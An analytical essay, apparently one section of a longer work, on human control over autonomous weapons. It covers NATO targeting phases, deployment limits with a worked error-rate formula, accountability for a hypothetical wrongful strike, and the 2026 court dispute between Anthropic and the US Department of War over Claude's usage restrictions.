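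Cummings argues that a pilot contributes little to an attack on a fixed target, much as in Ekelhof's example of bombing through cloud, and that a Tomahawk missile can do the pilot's job more accurately. The most meaningful human decision is therefore made earlier, when people choose which targets to attack and under what conditions.

Cummings proposes two layers of certification. Commanders would certify that a target is legitimate and state the conditions under which it remains so. Manufacturers and the armed forces would have to prove, to international standards that do not yet exist, that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. The weapon would also have to follow the rules of engagement and resist hacking. Cummings wants to end US manufacturers' legal protection against claims over battlefield accidents, so that they share the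 burden of proof. Cummings thinks armed forces would be obliged to use any weapon that passed.

Cummings judged that a Tomahawk met the standard against static, well-mapped targets, but that no weapon relying on machine learning could meet it against moving or unexpected ones, and that people should keep identifying those targets. Recognition software has improved a great deal since then. Cummings also urged caution because engineers did not know how to predict when such software would misidentify something or how to test for all its possible errors, and this reason has held up better.

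The strategic layer is less secure than Cummings suggests, because a missile that reliably reaches its coordinates will still hit the wrong target if someone chose the wrong coordinates. In 1999 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists because the coordinates were wrong and the review missed the error. Cummings says the line of accountability in that case was at least "quite clear". It was not clear after the Minab school strike, which apparently involved a Tomahawk, because several people and offices had missed chances to correct the outdated target data.

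It is also hard to prove that a munition is "better than human". If trained crews wrongly attack one civilian truck in 1,000, the munition would need about 3,000 trials in the same conditions without a wrongful attack to show, with 95% confidence, that it does no worse. The army would have to measure the crews' rate too. Its wartime records are little help, since they list some of the trucks that crews hit by mistake but hardly any of those that crews considered and spared. A lower average error rate might also conceal errors of a different kind. For example, a munition might make half as many mistakes as the crews, but most of those mistakes might be attacks on ambulances.

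The army might be able to produce this evidence and keep it current for radars in an empty desert. For trucks on a public road, it would need a new comparison whenever the software, traffic or enemy's methods changed substantially. Until it had one, the certificate would not justify taking the decision away from an operator who had time to look at the truck.

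## Rules of engagement and limits on deployment

A weapon that has passed its tests and reviews can still do great harm if someone sends it to the wrong place. Commanders and their staffs choose the place, usually after the war has begun. They decide what the fighting should achieve, which targets would help achieve it, which weapon suits each target and what restrictions apply to its use. Armed forces call this targeting, and most of it happens before anyone fires.

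Two studies of NATO targeting examine who decides what. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's targeting process*, went through the alliance's 2008 doctrine phase by phase. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, used a later edition, spoke with more than 50 practitioners, took part in targeting courses and observed exercises.

### Six phases of targeting

The process starts with political decisions by the North Atlantic Council, on which every NATO member has a representative. The Council sets the goals of a campaign and approves broad sets of targets, such as ground forces or supply depots. It can also list some targets as urgent. Suppose it does this for the mobile rocket launchers that the munition in the first section searches for. Six phases follow, though in practice they overlap and staffs often return to an earlier one.

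In the first phase, the commander of the whole campaign turns the council's goals into military tasks. "Protect our aircraft" might become "stop launchers from firing on the northern air route". Staff also decide how to measure success and whether a task needs violence. According to Ekelhof, the council's guidance is often vague, and unclear goals cause problems in every later phase.

The second phase, target development, is one of the longest. Analysts can spend months studying the enemy's forces as a system to find weak points. Other staff then vet each target by checking that the intelligence on it is still correct. For example, insurgents may use a hospital as a command center and leave a week later, after which local people start to return. Vetting should also have caught the change at the Minab school.

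Staff then validate the target by asking whether attacking it would serve the commander's goals, whether the law and the rules of engagement allow it, and what harm to civilians is likely. A board that usually includes legal and political advisers discusses the target, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends it. A Pentagon intelligence specialist told Ekelhof that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90% of targeting.

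In the third phase, staff work out which weapon could achieve the desired effect, estimate the harm to civilians and recommend precautions. They first consider the munition at this stage, as one of several options. Roorda expects staff to reject it for any target against which it would not work or could not meet legal standards.

The commander then assigns the target and the weapon to a unit and passes on the restrictions from the earlier phases. These can be loose if the commander trusts the unit to obey the law without them, and strict if not. With an autonomous weapon, that trust has to be based partly on test results.

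In the fifth phase, the unit plans the mission in more detail and carries it out. Its planners consider the time of day, the daily routines of local civilians and how far fragments would fly. The operator who launches the munition becomes involved only in this phase.

Finally, staff assess whether the attack worked and whether it was lawful. They may not be able to see civilian casualties from the air, so they sometimes need people on the ground. They use what they learn when setting tasks for the next round.

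Self-defense largely bypasses these phases because a ship's crew facing an incoming missile has no time for a target board. The process is therefore a poor guide to how people control defensive systems like Phalanx.

Rules of engagement apply throughout. Staff check targets against them during the second phase, and individual allies may add restrictions, known as caveats. Officers usually write these rules for human readers. A rule that forbids attacks within 500 meters of a hospital can become a setting on a munition, but a rule that lets soldiers fire on anyone who shows hostile intent can't be converted until somebody decides which sensor readings count as hostile intent. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon therefore has to turn such rules into limits on where, when and against what the weapon may operate.

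### What the pilot decides

After all this planning, the person who fires may have little left to decide. In the example Umbrello borrowed from Ekelhof, an F-16 pilot bombs a military compound through cloud. According to Ekelhof's 2018 blog post for the ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, the pilot receives the planners' assessments, the exact aim point and a weather forecast before takeoff.

Once the compound is within range, the aircraft's computer suggests the best moment for release, the pilot presses a switch, and the bombs steer themselves by satellite signals. Because the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not have to ask for permission in flight. The pilot never gathers intelligence on the target or analyzes whether the attack is lawful.

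A human is in the loop, but Ekelhof places the strike under "distributed control", because many people made the critical decisions at different stages.

That is a fair description of this mission, but the weather makes the pilot's role unusually small. On a clear day, a pilot might see something wrong and hold back. This pilot would have no way of noticing if the compound had become a school since the last check.

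Roorda argues that the most important decision, whoever makes it, is the decision to let an attack pass its point of no return, after which people can no longer influence its direct effects. For a sniper, that point comes when the shooter pulls the trigger. For a cruise missile that accepts new instructions in flight, it comes when there is no longer time to send any. For a weapon that searches an area for tanks by itself, it comes at launch, before anyone knows which tank it will hit.

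The person who lets an attack proceed has to judge whether its effects will be lawful. That requires knowing the situation, the weapon, the relevant rules, how reliable the intelligence is and what might change before impact. Anyone who is not convinced should postpone or cancel the attack.

### Planned and dynamic targeting

The F-16 mission is an example of planned targeting, which doctrine calls deliberate targeting. Staff knew about the compound in time to study it and schedule an attack. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear unexpectedly or that staff knew about but had not found in time. Roorda contrasts "enemy vehicle X at location Y" with "enemy vehicles of a certain type".

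Dynamic targeting follows much the same steps, but people have to rush them. A pilot may take off knowing only which area to patrol and for how long. Details of a target then arrive by radio, and can be so brief that the pilot doesn't know what kind of target it is or why it matters. But somebody still has to collect more information on that particular target, and someone with the authority has to approve the attack.

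Armed forces may have to work this way more often than they would like. Ekelhof reports that NATO members overestimated their capacity in the Balkans in the late 1990s, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State. In such campaigns they can run out of prepared targets within days or weeks, partly because NATO may start a war with few targets ready, since studying another country's weak points in peacetime is politically sensitive.

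Staff choose a type of target and an area, and the launcher-hunting munition finds the particular vehicle. This is a kind of dynamic targeting, but without the step in which someone vets and approves the vehicle after it is found.

### The "wider loop"

Some people think this missing step need not matter. The Dutch government held that commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack, a position that became known as the "wider loop" approach. Roorda similarly argues that IHL requires an attack to have lawful effects but doesn't require the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians. On this view, a human is out of the loop only if one defines the loop very narrowly.

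Amoroso and Tamburrini make the main objection in *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 paper for the scholars' group ICRAC. They accept that the Dutch approach may work for planned attacks on targets whose location is known, but find it "largely unhelpful" for targets of opportunity, which planners cannot examine in advance. They also worry about populated areas. The state owes civilians there constant care, but once the weapon is on its way, nobody acting for the state can influence what happens to them. The problem is worse for a loitering weapon, because the conditions that justified the launch may change while it circles.

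Planning also governs dynamic targeting, but this doesn't answer the objection to the Dutch approach. In the ICRC post, Ekelhof points out that dynamic targeting takes a great deal of preparation, and that strategy, law and rules of engagement apply to it just as they do to planned attacks. This is true of a pilot on patrol, but a person also approves the pilot's target after it appears, and no one does this for the munition's target.

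Roorda's better reply is that planners who cannot examine the target can reduce what they don't know by shrinking the area, shortening the mission, choosing targets that look nothing like civilian objects, gathering more intelligence, warning people or sealing off the area. If doubts remain, the commander shouldn't launch. Control through the wider loop is then only as good as the limits set during planning. As a result, commanders may restrict a more sophisticated weapon more tightly because they find it harder to predict, which Roorda calls a paradox.

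Amoroso and Tamburrini would make human choice of each target the default and allow exceptions only by international agreement. For a planned attack, a person would only need to confirm that nothing important had changed. For a system that defends a ship or base against missiles, a supervisor with a veto might be enough. They would reject any weapon that attacks without human involvement after launch, which seems to rule out the Harpy. Their rule protects civilians better than the wider loop does, but it would also forbid autonomous attacks on isolated radars, where a person's approval might add little.

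Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, takes nearly the opposite view in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He thinks one deliberate human decision to make a lawful attack is enough, provided the weapon stays within authorized bounds. One example is a bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armored vehicles, with each munition picking its own vehicle within seconds. Giving every munition its own operator would take 40 people. This is a good argument against requiring approval of every hit on a group that somebody has already chosen, but it is weaker when the weapon must first detect whether there is anything to attack.

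### Moving decisions earlier in Afghanistan

Experience in Afghanistan provides some evidence that decisions made earlier can save lives. According to CNA (2018), a US military research organization, misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces there. In May 2011, soldiers in Kunar province who had been attacked every day for a week saw people digging and moving rocks on the next ridge. One seemed to be carrying a weapon, and the commander approved an attack in self-defense. It killed one girl and wounded four others, all aged 6 to 17, who had been cutting grass with sickles.

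New orders did not help much at first. The coalition introduced rules for approving operations in 2005 and a directive on tactics in 2007, which it rewrote in 2008, but serious incidents continued. After at least 26 civilians died at Bala Balouk in May 2009, a new commander, General Stanley McChrystal, changed how the coalition planned. Planners looked for alternatives to artillery and bombs, such as putting snipers in position beforehand. They also used surveillance to learn what normal civilian life looked like in an area, so soldiers would be less likely to mistake it for a threat. The coalition caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent harm to its missions or its own troops.

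Several changes came at once, including better training, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Soldiers still made the final decision, but planning left them with fewer decisions to make in a hurry and better information for the rest. This supports using control in planning to help the person who fires, but it is not evidence that planning can replace that person.

An attack in Uruzgan province in February 2010 supports the same interpretation. Analysts watching drone video had reported children in a convoy, but the drone's crew did not pass this on to the ground troops who made the decision. Helicopters fired on the vehicles and caused 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped when they saw people running in the brightly colored clothes that Afghan women often wear. The case shows that human judgment fails, as CNA argues, but a late human observation also ended the attack.

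CNA makes a stronger case that the process around a weapon can matter more than the weapon. During one period in Afghanistan, drones, despite their good cameras and small warheads, had civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft. The analysts blamed the targeting process, such as its complicated chain of command and poor information sharing. They also traced the 2003 Patriot shootdown of the US Navy jet partly to planning, since nobody had set up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

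### The limits a commander can set

A safe corridor is one kind of deployment limit. In a 2020 report for SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin and colleagues sort such measures into controls on the weapon's settings, on its surroundings and on how people interact with it. Experts at their 2019 workshop disagreed about whether better technology could one day replace human judgment, but they agreed that users need all three kinds of control.

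Boulanin and colleagues argue that an attack legally begins when someone activates the weapon, because from then on it endangers anything in the area that fits its target profile. The commander must therefore be able to foresee at launch, with reasonable certainty, what the weapon might do anywhere in the area until it stops. IHL sets no maximum area or duration, but tighter limits make it easier to make that judgment honestly.

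Limits on target type follow from the rule of distinction. A commander can usually assume that a warship will still be a military objective in an hour. That assumption is riskier for a bridge, which is a military objective only while its use or location gives it military importance. It is riskier still for people, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment. Boulanin and colleagues therefore think that weapons directed at people are likely to need close human supervision everywhere.

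Limits on area and duration support the rules on proportionality and precautions. Staff estimate the likely harm from what they know of a place, and that knowledge goes out of date. It goes out of date faster when the target is moving. Half an hour after it is sighted, a ship that can travel at 50 km an hour may be anywhere within 25 km of where it was seen, an area of almost 2,000 km². Since this area grows with the square of the delay, halving the time between sighting and attack cuts the area to a quarter.

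The United States once built a weapon much like the munition in the first section and decided such limits were not enough. According to CNAS, engineers developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System after the 1991 Gulf War to find ballistic missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles (about 160 km²) and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. It did well in tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because officials thought the risk of attacking the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search area or mission length grew. A data link would have let operators intervene, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to jam.

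A cap on engagements relates to the ban on indiscriminate attacks, which covers attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The commander should at least know the number and type of munitions the weapon can release.

Commanders can also choose places without civilians or try to keep civilians out. At sea they can declare an exclusion zone, and on land they can put up barriers and warning signs. CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine from 1979, used sound to detect submarines and did not attack surface ships, so it posed very little danger to civilians. Fences and signs around land minefields protected civilians much less well, which helps to explain why many states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. Even in an area that should have no civilians, the commander has to apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

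The last kind of limit is a way to stop the weapon. IHL requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that a person should be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in all but the most static and predictable surroundings. This can take many people. They cite a formula from the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that requires one person per vehicle, one per payload, and one safety officer. One drone with one payload would need three people, and ten such drones would need 21.

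If the enemy jams the link, nobody can use the stop function. Designers can add an automatic one that makes the weapon land, return or destroy itself when it leaves its area or runs out of time. But this works only for conditions the weapon can detect, and it wouldn't react to a school bus that has just entered the valley. A commander who expects jamming therefore has to set the other limits as though no one will be able to intervene.

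### How much area and time matter

Staff can make a rough estimate of how much these limits help. If the weapon examines everything in its area, the number of wrongful engagements to expect is about

*r* × *A* × *T* × *p*.

Here *r* is the number of civilian objects resembling the target that appear per square kilometer per hour, *A* is the area in square kilometers, *T* is the time in hours and *p* is the chance that the weapon wrongly engages each object.

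Suppose that in a farming district one truck or crane resembling a launcher appears in every 2 km² each hour, so *r* is 0.5, and that the weapon wrongly engages 2% of them. In an area of 4 km² over two hours, it would encounter four such objects and make an expected 0.08 wrongful engagements. Over 100 km² and 24 hours, it would encounter 1,200 and make an expected 24 wrongful engagements.

| Area | Time | Similar civilian objects | Expected wrongful engagements |
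|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km² | 2 hours | 4 | 0.08 |
| 4 km² | 24 hours | 48 | 0.96 |
| 100 km² | 2 hours | 100 | 2 |
| 100 km² | 24 hours | 1,200 | 24 |

The software is equally accurate in every row. Choosing an area 25 times larger and a period 12 times longer is the commander's decision, and it makes the risk 300 times greater. With the same assumed traffic and error rate, the expected number of wrongful engagements in half an hour over the American system's 160 km² would be 0.8.

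A commander can also use the formula to trade one limit for another. To keep the expected number at or below 0.08 in this district, the area in km² multiplied by the time in hours must not exceed 8. That allows 4 km² for two hours or 16 km² for half an hour. If traffic were ten times heavier, the weapon could search the 4 km² for only 12 minutes.

These figures assume a weapon with plenty of ammunition. A cap on engagements firmly limits the damage however bad the software is, so a weapon that may strike only twice cannot destroy 24 trucks. But a cap does not make the permitted strikes accurate. If the munition has one warhead and the launchers have already left, it has about an 8% chance of hitting something civilian in the small area. In the large area, it would almost certainly hit something civilian if it could search the whole area for a day. The cap also has to cover the whole mission,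 because 30 munitions with one warhead each can still make 30 mistakes.

The least reliable number is usually *r*. Staff can estimate it from surveillance, but a monthly average is a poor guide to a market day or a morning when refugees take to the road. The value of *p* comes from tests and is subject to all their problems. Even 300 trials without an error would allow for up to 12 wrongful engagements in the largest case.

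The formula counts engagements rather than people. A bus with 40 passengers counts the same as an empty truck, and a family next to a real launcher doesn't count at all. The formula also leaves out the military value of the attack, so a low result is not enough to determine whether the attack is proportionate.

Averages can also hide errors that occur together. In the small area, independent errors would mean about an 8% chance of at least one wrongful strike, and more than one would be very unlikely. But suppose the four objects are identical trucks from one construction firm, and the software will mistake either all of them for launchers or none. If the chance of that mistake is 2%, the expected number of wrongful strikes is still 0.08, but there is a 2% chance of destroying all four trucks. A commander who looked only at the expected number would see no difference between the two cases.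 If the software did make the mistake, a cap of one engagement would limit the loss to one truck.

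## Organizational accountability

Suppose the munition mistakes one of the construction firm's trucks for a missile launcher, because the truck carries a folded concrete pump, and the strike kills the driver. To find out why this happened and try to prevent a repeat, the army needs institutional control, the control an organization exercises through its procedures, approvals, records and sanctions. A named person has to take responsibility for each decision and sign for it. People need a way to report incidents, investigators need access to the records, and someone needs the power to punish misconduct and withdraw the weapon. These arrangements also help before anything goes wrong, since an engineer who has to sign for a threshold has more reason to think about it.

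### Following one strike back

Two days after the strike, the firm's owner complains to the army. If the army had no channel for complaints, its files would probably still list the strike as a success, because the munition reported detecting a launcher and then hit something. The weapon's recorded error rate would also be lower than its true rate.

Investigators start with the data the munition transmitted before impact: its position, its last picture, the score it gave the truck and the software version (6). The munition was inside its permitted area and working as designed. Without this log, they could not tell a software mistake from a wrongly entered boundary, and they might well suspect the operator because everyone knows the operator's name.

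The next document is the mission order, in which a named commander approved a two-hour search of 4 km² based on a three-week-old traffic estimate. The firm began work in the valley after the estimate was made. If the staff had not recorded the estimate and its date, nobody could check whether they had ignored the firm's trucks or never known about them.

The lawyers who reviewed the munition approved it on condition that staff check civilian traffic on the day of each mission. Somebody cut this condition from the manual while shortening the text. Because the manual has no named owner, the investigators never learn who cut it or why. They can restore the condition, but they can't ask that person whether anything else was cut.

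The test report covers version 4 of the software, but an official approved the move to version 6 as a minor update. Earlier, three contractors had labeled a picture of a similar pump truck. Two called it a launcher and one disagreed, and the engineers kept only the majority's answer. The investigators never find out about the discarded label, which was the earliest warning anyone had.

The army now has to act on what it knows, so an officer with the authority to suspend version 6 does so in every unit. If nobody had that authority, other units would keep launching it while the investigators wrote their report. The army may also discipline the official who approved the update, if that person knew the tests were out of date. Without sanctions, the lawyers' conditions would be little more than advice. But people who expect harsh punishment report fewer mistakes, and this investigation began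 with a report. Civil aviation eases the problem by keeping safety investigations separate from decisions about blame.

A Hoover Institution essay recommends aviation as a model. After a crash, investigators ask whether the user or the technology failed, then go back through the logs to find who was responsible for the poor training or the faulty part. The essay argues that an autonomous weapon is most autonomous when in use, so an inquiry limited to that moment will often fail to find anyone responsible. Human control is greater at earlier stages, and greatest in the political decisions and early research.

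The advice to investigate incidents afterward is sound, but the comparison with aviation is optimistic. An airliner carries a recorder built to survive a crash, and its disappearance is hard to hide. A munition destroys itself, often in enemy territory, and the army that launched it usually investigates its own conduct. The people who begin a weapons program have the widest choice but know the least about where the weapon will be used, so it is also misleading to say that control is greatest at the start.

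Even a complete record is useless if it never reaches the right person, as happened with the analyst's note about the Minab school.

### The problem of many hands

At least five people contributed to the driver's death, and each has an excuse. The contractors gave their honest opinion of a picture, the engineers followed normal practice, the official thought the update was minor, the editor of the manual was trying to make it readable, and the commander used the estimate the staff provided. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which many people each contribute a little to a harm and none of them seems responsible for it.

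A simple calculation shows why the excuse is tempting and what is wrong with it. Suppose four people each have a 70% chance of noticing that concrete pumps resemble launchers, independently of the others. The probability that all four miss it is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If each relaxes, trusting the others to catch any problem, and notices only 40% of the time, the probability rises to 0.6⁴, or about 13%, which is 16 times higher.

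If only one of them had relaxed, the risk would have been 1.6%, so each can say that their own lapse added less than one percentage point. But because all four relaxed, any one of them could have halved the risk by being careful. Each lapse adds much more risk when the others have lapsed too.

Better records help investigators find out who did what, but even when that is known, there may be no single lapse bad enough to deserve serious blame.

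One response is to give each group its own legal duties. *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control* (Hughes, 2020) places the autonomous weapon at the center of four "layers of control". Political leaders decide whether to fight with such weapons at all. Procurement reviewers decide which weapons to approve and for what situations. Developers decide how the weapon should recognize targets and civilians, and users decide how to employ it in an attack. If all four groups apply the law correctly, the weapon is left with only the freedom the law allows.

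Hughes treats the weapon as the legal agent of these people, who act through it. Existing international law can then hold them responsible in most cases, without a new treaty that states are unlikely to agree on. Hughes suggests one modest addition, a form of responsibility for weapons reviewers, which makes sense because a reviewer who carelessly approves a bad weapon neither builds nor fires it.

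In the concrete-pump case, the layers help to sort the failures. The developers were responsible for the labels, procurement for the update, and the users for the old traffic estimate. The missing condition is harder to assign because the lawyers wrote it but the users never saw it. If an army assigns duties only within each layer, information like this can easily get lost between layers. Criminal law also usually requires intent or knowledge, so five careless acts may not make anyone criminally liable.

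Miller (2025) addresses that difficulty with an account of collective responsibility. In Miller's example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. Analysts study drone video and confirm the report, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each is responsible for their own act. Each is also jointly responsible for the killing, however small their part, because they all acted toward a shared goal that they could reach only together.

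Miller separates this moral responsibility from institutional responsibility, which comes with a person's role. For example, an army's rules might make only the commander answerable for the strike. Organizations design these roles, so they can redesign them to create new duties. The army could make one officer answerable for including every legal condition in the manual.

Miller thinks there may be grounds for holding a whole unit criminally liable for a very bad outcome, even if many members contributed very little or did things that would not normally be crimes. The unit might include people who failed to stop or report what others were doing, and commanders could be punished more heavily than their subordinates.

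This account fits the drone crew better than it fits the whole lifecycle. The crew members know each other's tasks and share an aim, but a contractor who labels pictures of trucks may not know that they are for a weapon. Miller extends responsibility to designers and manufacturers who knew that a weapon was dangerously unpredictable, but such a contractor would not know that either. An army that wants to share responsibility with these people has to tell them what their work is for. Punishing whole units also gives their members a reason to keep quiet about mistakes, so it is better reserved for deliberate or reckless conduct.

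Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum start from a narrower idea, accountability as the obligation to explain one's conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament. Their framework for oversight has three layers. The technical layer is the machine and its controls, the socio-technical layer is the people working with it, and the governance layer is the institutions that supervise both. They consider each layer before, during and after deployment, which gives nine places to look for a means of control. For the munition, these might be filled as follows:

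| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Legal review and senior approval | Authority to suspend the weapon | Independent investigation |
| Socio-technical | Training, manuals and mission planning | Operators who watch for and report faults | Debriefings and handling of complaints |
| Technical | Tests and the target profile | Limits on area and time, and a log | Analysis of the log and new tests |

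The grid is most useful for finding empty cells. Verdiesen and Dignum later found much research on governance and on whom to hold accountable, but few methods for putting accountability into practice in the socio-technical layer. For surveillance drones, they proposed checking what people can observe before and after a flight, so that nobody needs to understand the drone's internal workings.

The invented strike has a gap in the same layer, because the army had a legal review and a log, but nobody was assigned to compare the manual with the lawyers' opinion. Filling the whole grid would not guarantee good control, though, because the grid doesn't measure how well each arrangement works, and even the old test report would fill its cell.

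### What "traceable" means

Investigators can trace a strike only if someone has kept the necessary information. At the GGE's session of August 31 to September 4, 2026, several delegations wanted the text under negotiation to call for "traceable" weapons. Mexico connected the term with accountability. Britain objected that technical experts generally mean something else by it, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

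Britain says traceability usually means the ability to reconstruct a system's lifecycle, its data lineage and the decision logic behind its outputs, rather than the ability to trace a weapon back to an accountable decision maker. Data lineage covers where the data came from, who labeled it and what engineers changed. Decision logic is how the system got from an input to an output. Britain thought the text would be clearer if it referred only to "explainability".

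For the pump truck, investigators could use data lineage to find the contractors' three labels, provided the engineers had kept them all. The decision logic is harder to recover, because nobody can tell why a neural network produced a result by looking at the numbers inside it. Engineers can, however, rerun version 6 on the same picture with the folded pump erased and see whether the score drops.

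They could not learn from any of this why an official treated version 6 as a minor update. The army needs approval records for that. Britain's sense of traceability therefore differs from Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven's "tracing" condition, which requires tracing to a person who understands the system. A weapon could have perfect data lineage and still fail that condition.

Britain is right to separate the two meanings, since a state could otherwise offer technical logs as proof of accountability. But replacing "traceable" with "explainable" might lose information, because an explanation of why the software gave the truck a high score would not necessarily include the history of the labels.

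### Suppliers and their contracts

Much of that history may belong to a private supplier. An army can use its contract to secure access to it, gain the right to audit the supplier, and require the supplier to report faults. A supplier can also use the contract to limit what the army does with its product.

A dispute over such limits reached US courts in 2026. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

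The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute between the department and Anthropic. In fall 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On January 9, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

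At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called these concerns understandable but said the department had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on February 26. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said current technology could not support some uses safely and reliably.

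The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defense contracts, and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. On March 6 the department ordered its offices to remove the products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later said operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (CGTN, 2026).

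Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the department had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed:

- On August 27, the federal court in California struck down one designation, as Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, reported. The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The department remained free to choose another supplier.
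- On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). By two votes to one, the judges ruled that Hegseth had acted within the limits of the second law and the Constitution. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's job, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarizes.

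On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse thought the full court would probably rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

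The California court also found that the terms had given Anthropic little control in practice. The company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude. The military version recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic could not see them. It could only object to a breach if it happened to learn of one, and refuse new terms.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. This would be a serious objection if the supplier could switch a system off during a battle. It is weaker against written limits that both sides know beforehand, although those can still leave officers unsure whether a borderline use is allowed. The government at first relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed systems,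 but later backed away from it.

A few hours after the designation, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, quotes the reported wording, under which the AI will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the wording is accurate, this clause adds little, because the department writes its own policy and its directive on autonomous weapons does not require an operator to approve each attack.

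Varella also cites five academics who argue that companies cannot be the final arbiters when governments make unreasonable demands. A company may know better than anyone how its model fails, so testers and lawyers should take its refusal to permit a use as a serious warning. But a refusal may not prevent that use, because the company can change its terms or the army can switch suppliers. The public often can't see those terms. Biddle (2026) recounts in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with four AI companies.

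The dispute also shows how slow withdrawal can be. US forces kept using Claude in the war on Iran after the designation, according to Varella. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that on September 11, more than six months after the removal order, the department was still preparing to move the last of its classified work to other systems by October. An army that found a dangerous fault in its targeting software could not wait that long. Its power to withdraw the software would be much more useful if it had a replacement ready or its staff had practiced working without it.

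### Agency shared with machines

All these arrangements depend on the assumption that an organization can divide control among people and then check how each of them used it. Bode (2025) doubts that it is so simple, arguing in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that when people work with AI, the ability to decide and act arises from their interaction with it. She calls this "distributed agency". Examining the person and the machine separately cannot explain this agency, so she thinks militaries should stop treating it as a straightforward problem to solve.

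One good objection to naming decision owners is that they could become "moral crumple zones". The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined this term for people who absorb the blame for a system they barely influenced, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. An army could put a name beside every approval without giving the named people any real influence over the system.

An army can use its records to test whether officers are really reviewing targets. Suppose the records show that an officer approved all of the last 400 targets, in an average of five seconds each. Five seconds is too short to check whether the software was right, even if it was right every time. Investigators therefore learn little from the officer's signature and should turn to whoever designed the post and set the pace. To notice the problem, they need more than a list of names and approvals. They also need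 records of what the screen showed, how long the officer had and how often anyone in that post refuses.

A harder question is whether the machine's part in a decision leaves something that no person can answer for. Bode herself rejects the idea of a machine agency separate from human processes, since people design the software and label its data. Investigators can usually trace a single munition's part in a decision back to those people, but this is more difficult with networks of systems. One program might choose the area, another might estimate the number of civilians in it, and the munition might rely on both. An army with ten such programs has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and it is unlikely to test them all. A failure may come from a combination that nobody chose. Even so, somebody decided to connect the programs, and the army can hold that person accountable for doing so without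 a test.

Bode recommends that militaries map how much room each practice leaves for human decisions, judge where that is acceptable, and write guidelines and train people accordingly. Organizations can do all of this, so her objection is compatible with managing distributed agency. But it counts against the belief that an army has dealt with the problem once it has named someone for every position on its organization chart.

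She argues that people who work with a machine in a certain way for long enough come to regard that way as appropriate, which is her most difficult point for any internal system of accountability. If everyone in a unit approves targets in five seconds, an investigator from the same army may conclude that the officer followed normal practice, much as the American inquiry did with the Patriot crew. The army could make this less likely by writing down, before it fields the weapon, how long a proper check should take, and by having someone outside the unit compare that figure with the time operators take.

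## Whether judgment in advance can replace judgment at the time of attack

In the invented strike on the pump truck, people made all their decisions before the launch, and nobody looked at the truck. Perhaps those decisions were careless. With better labels, newer tests and a fresh traffic estimate, the munition might not have hit the truck. Or perhaps somebody should have looked at the truck before the munition hit it, however careful the earlier decisions were.

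People who accept that control runs through a weapon's whole lifecycle disagree about whether good decisions in advance can replace a person's decision at the time of attack. Some think they can, at least for some weapons in some places. Others think they only supplement that decision, which a person must still make.

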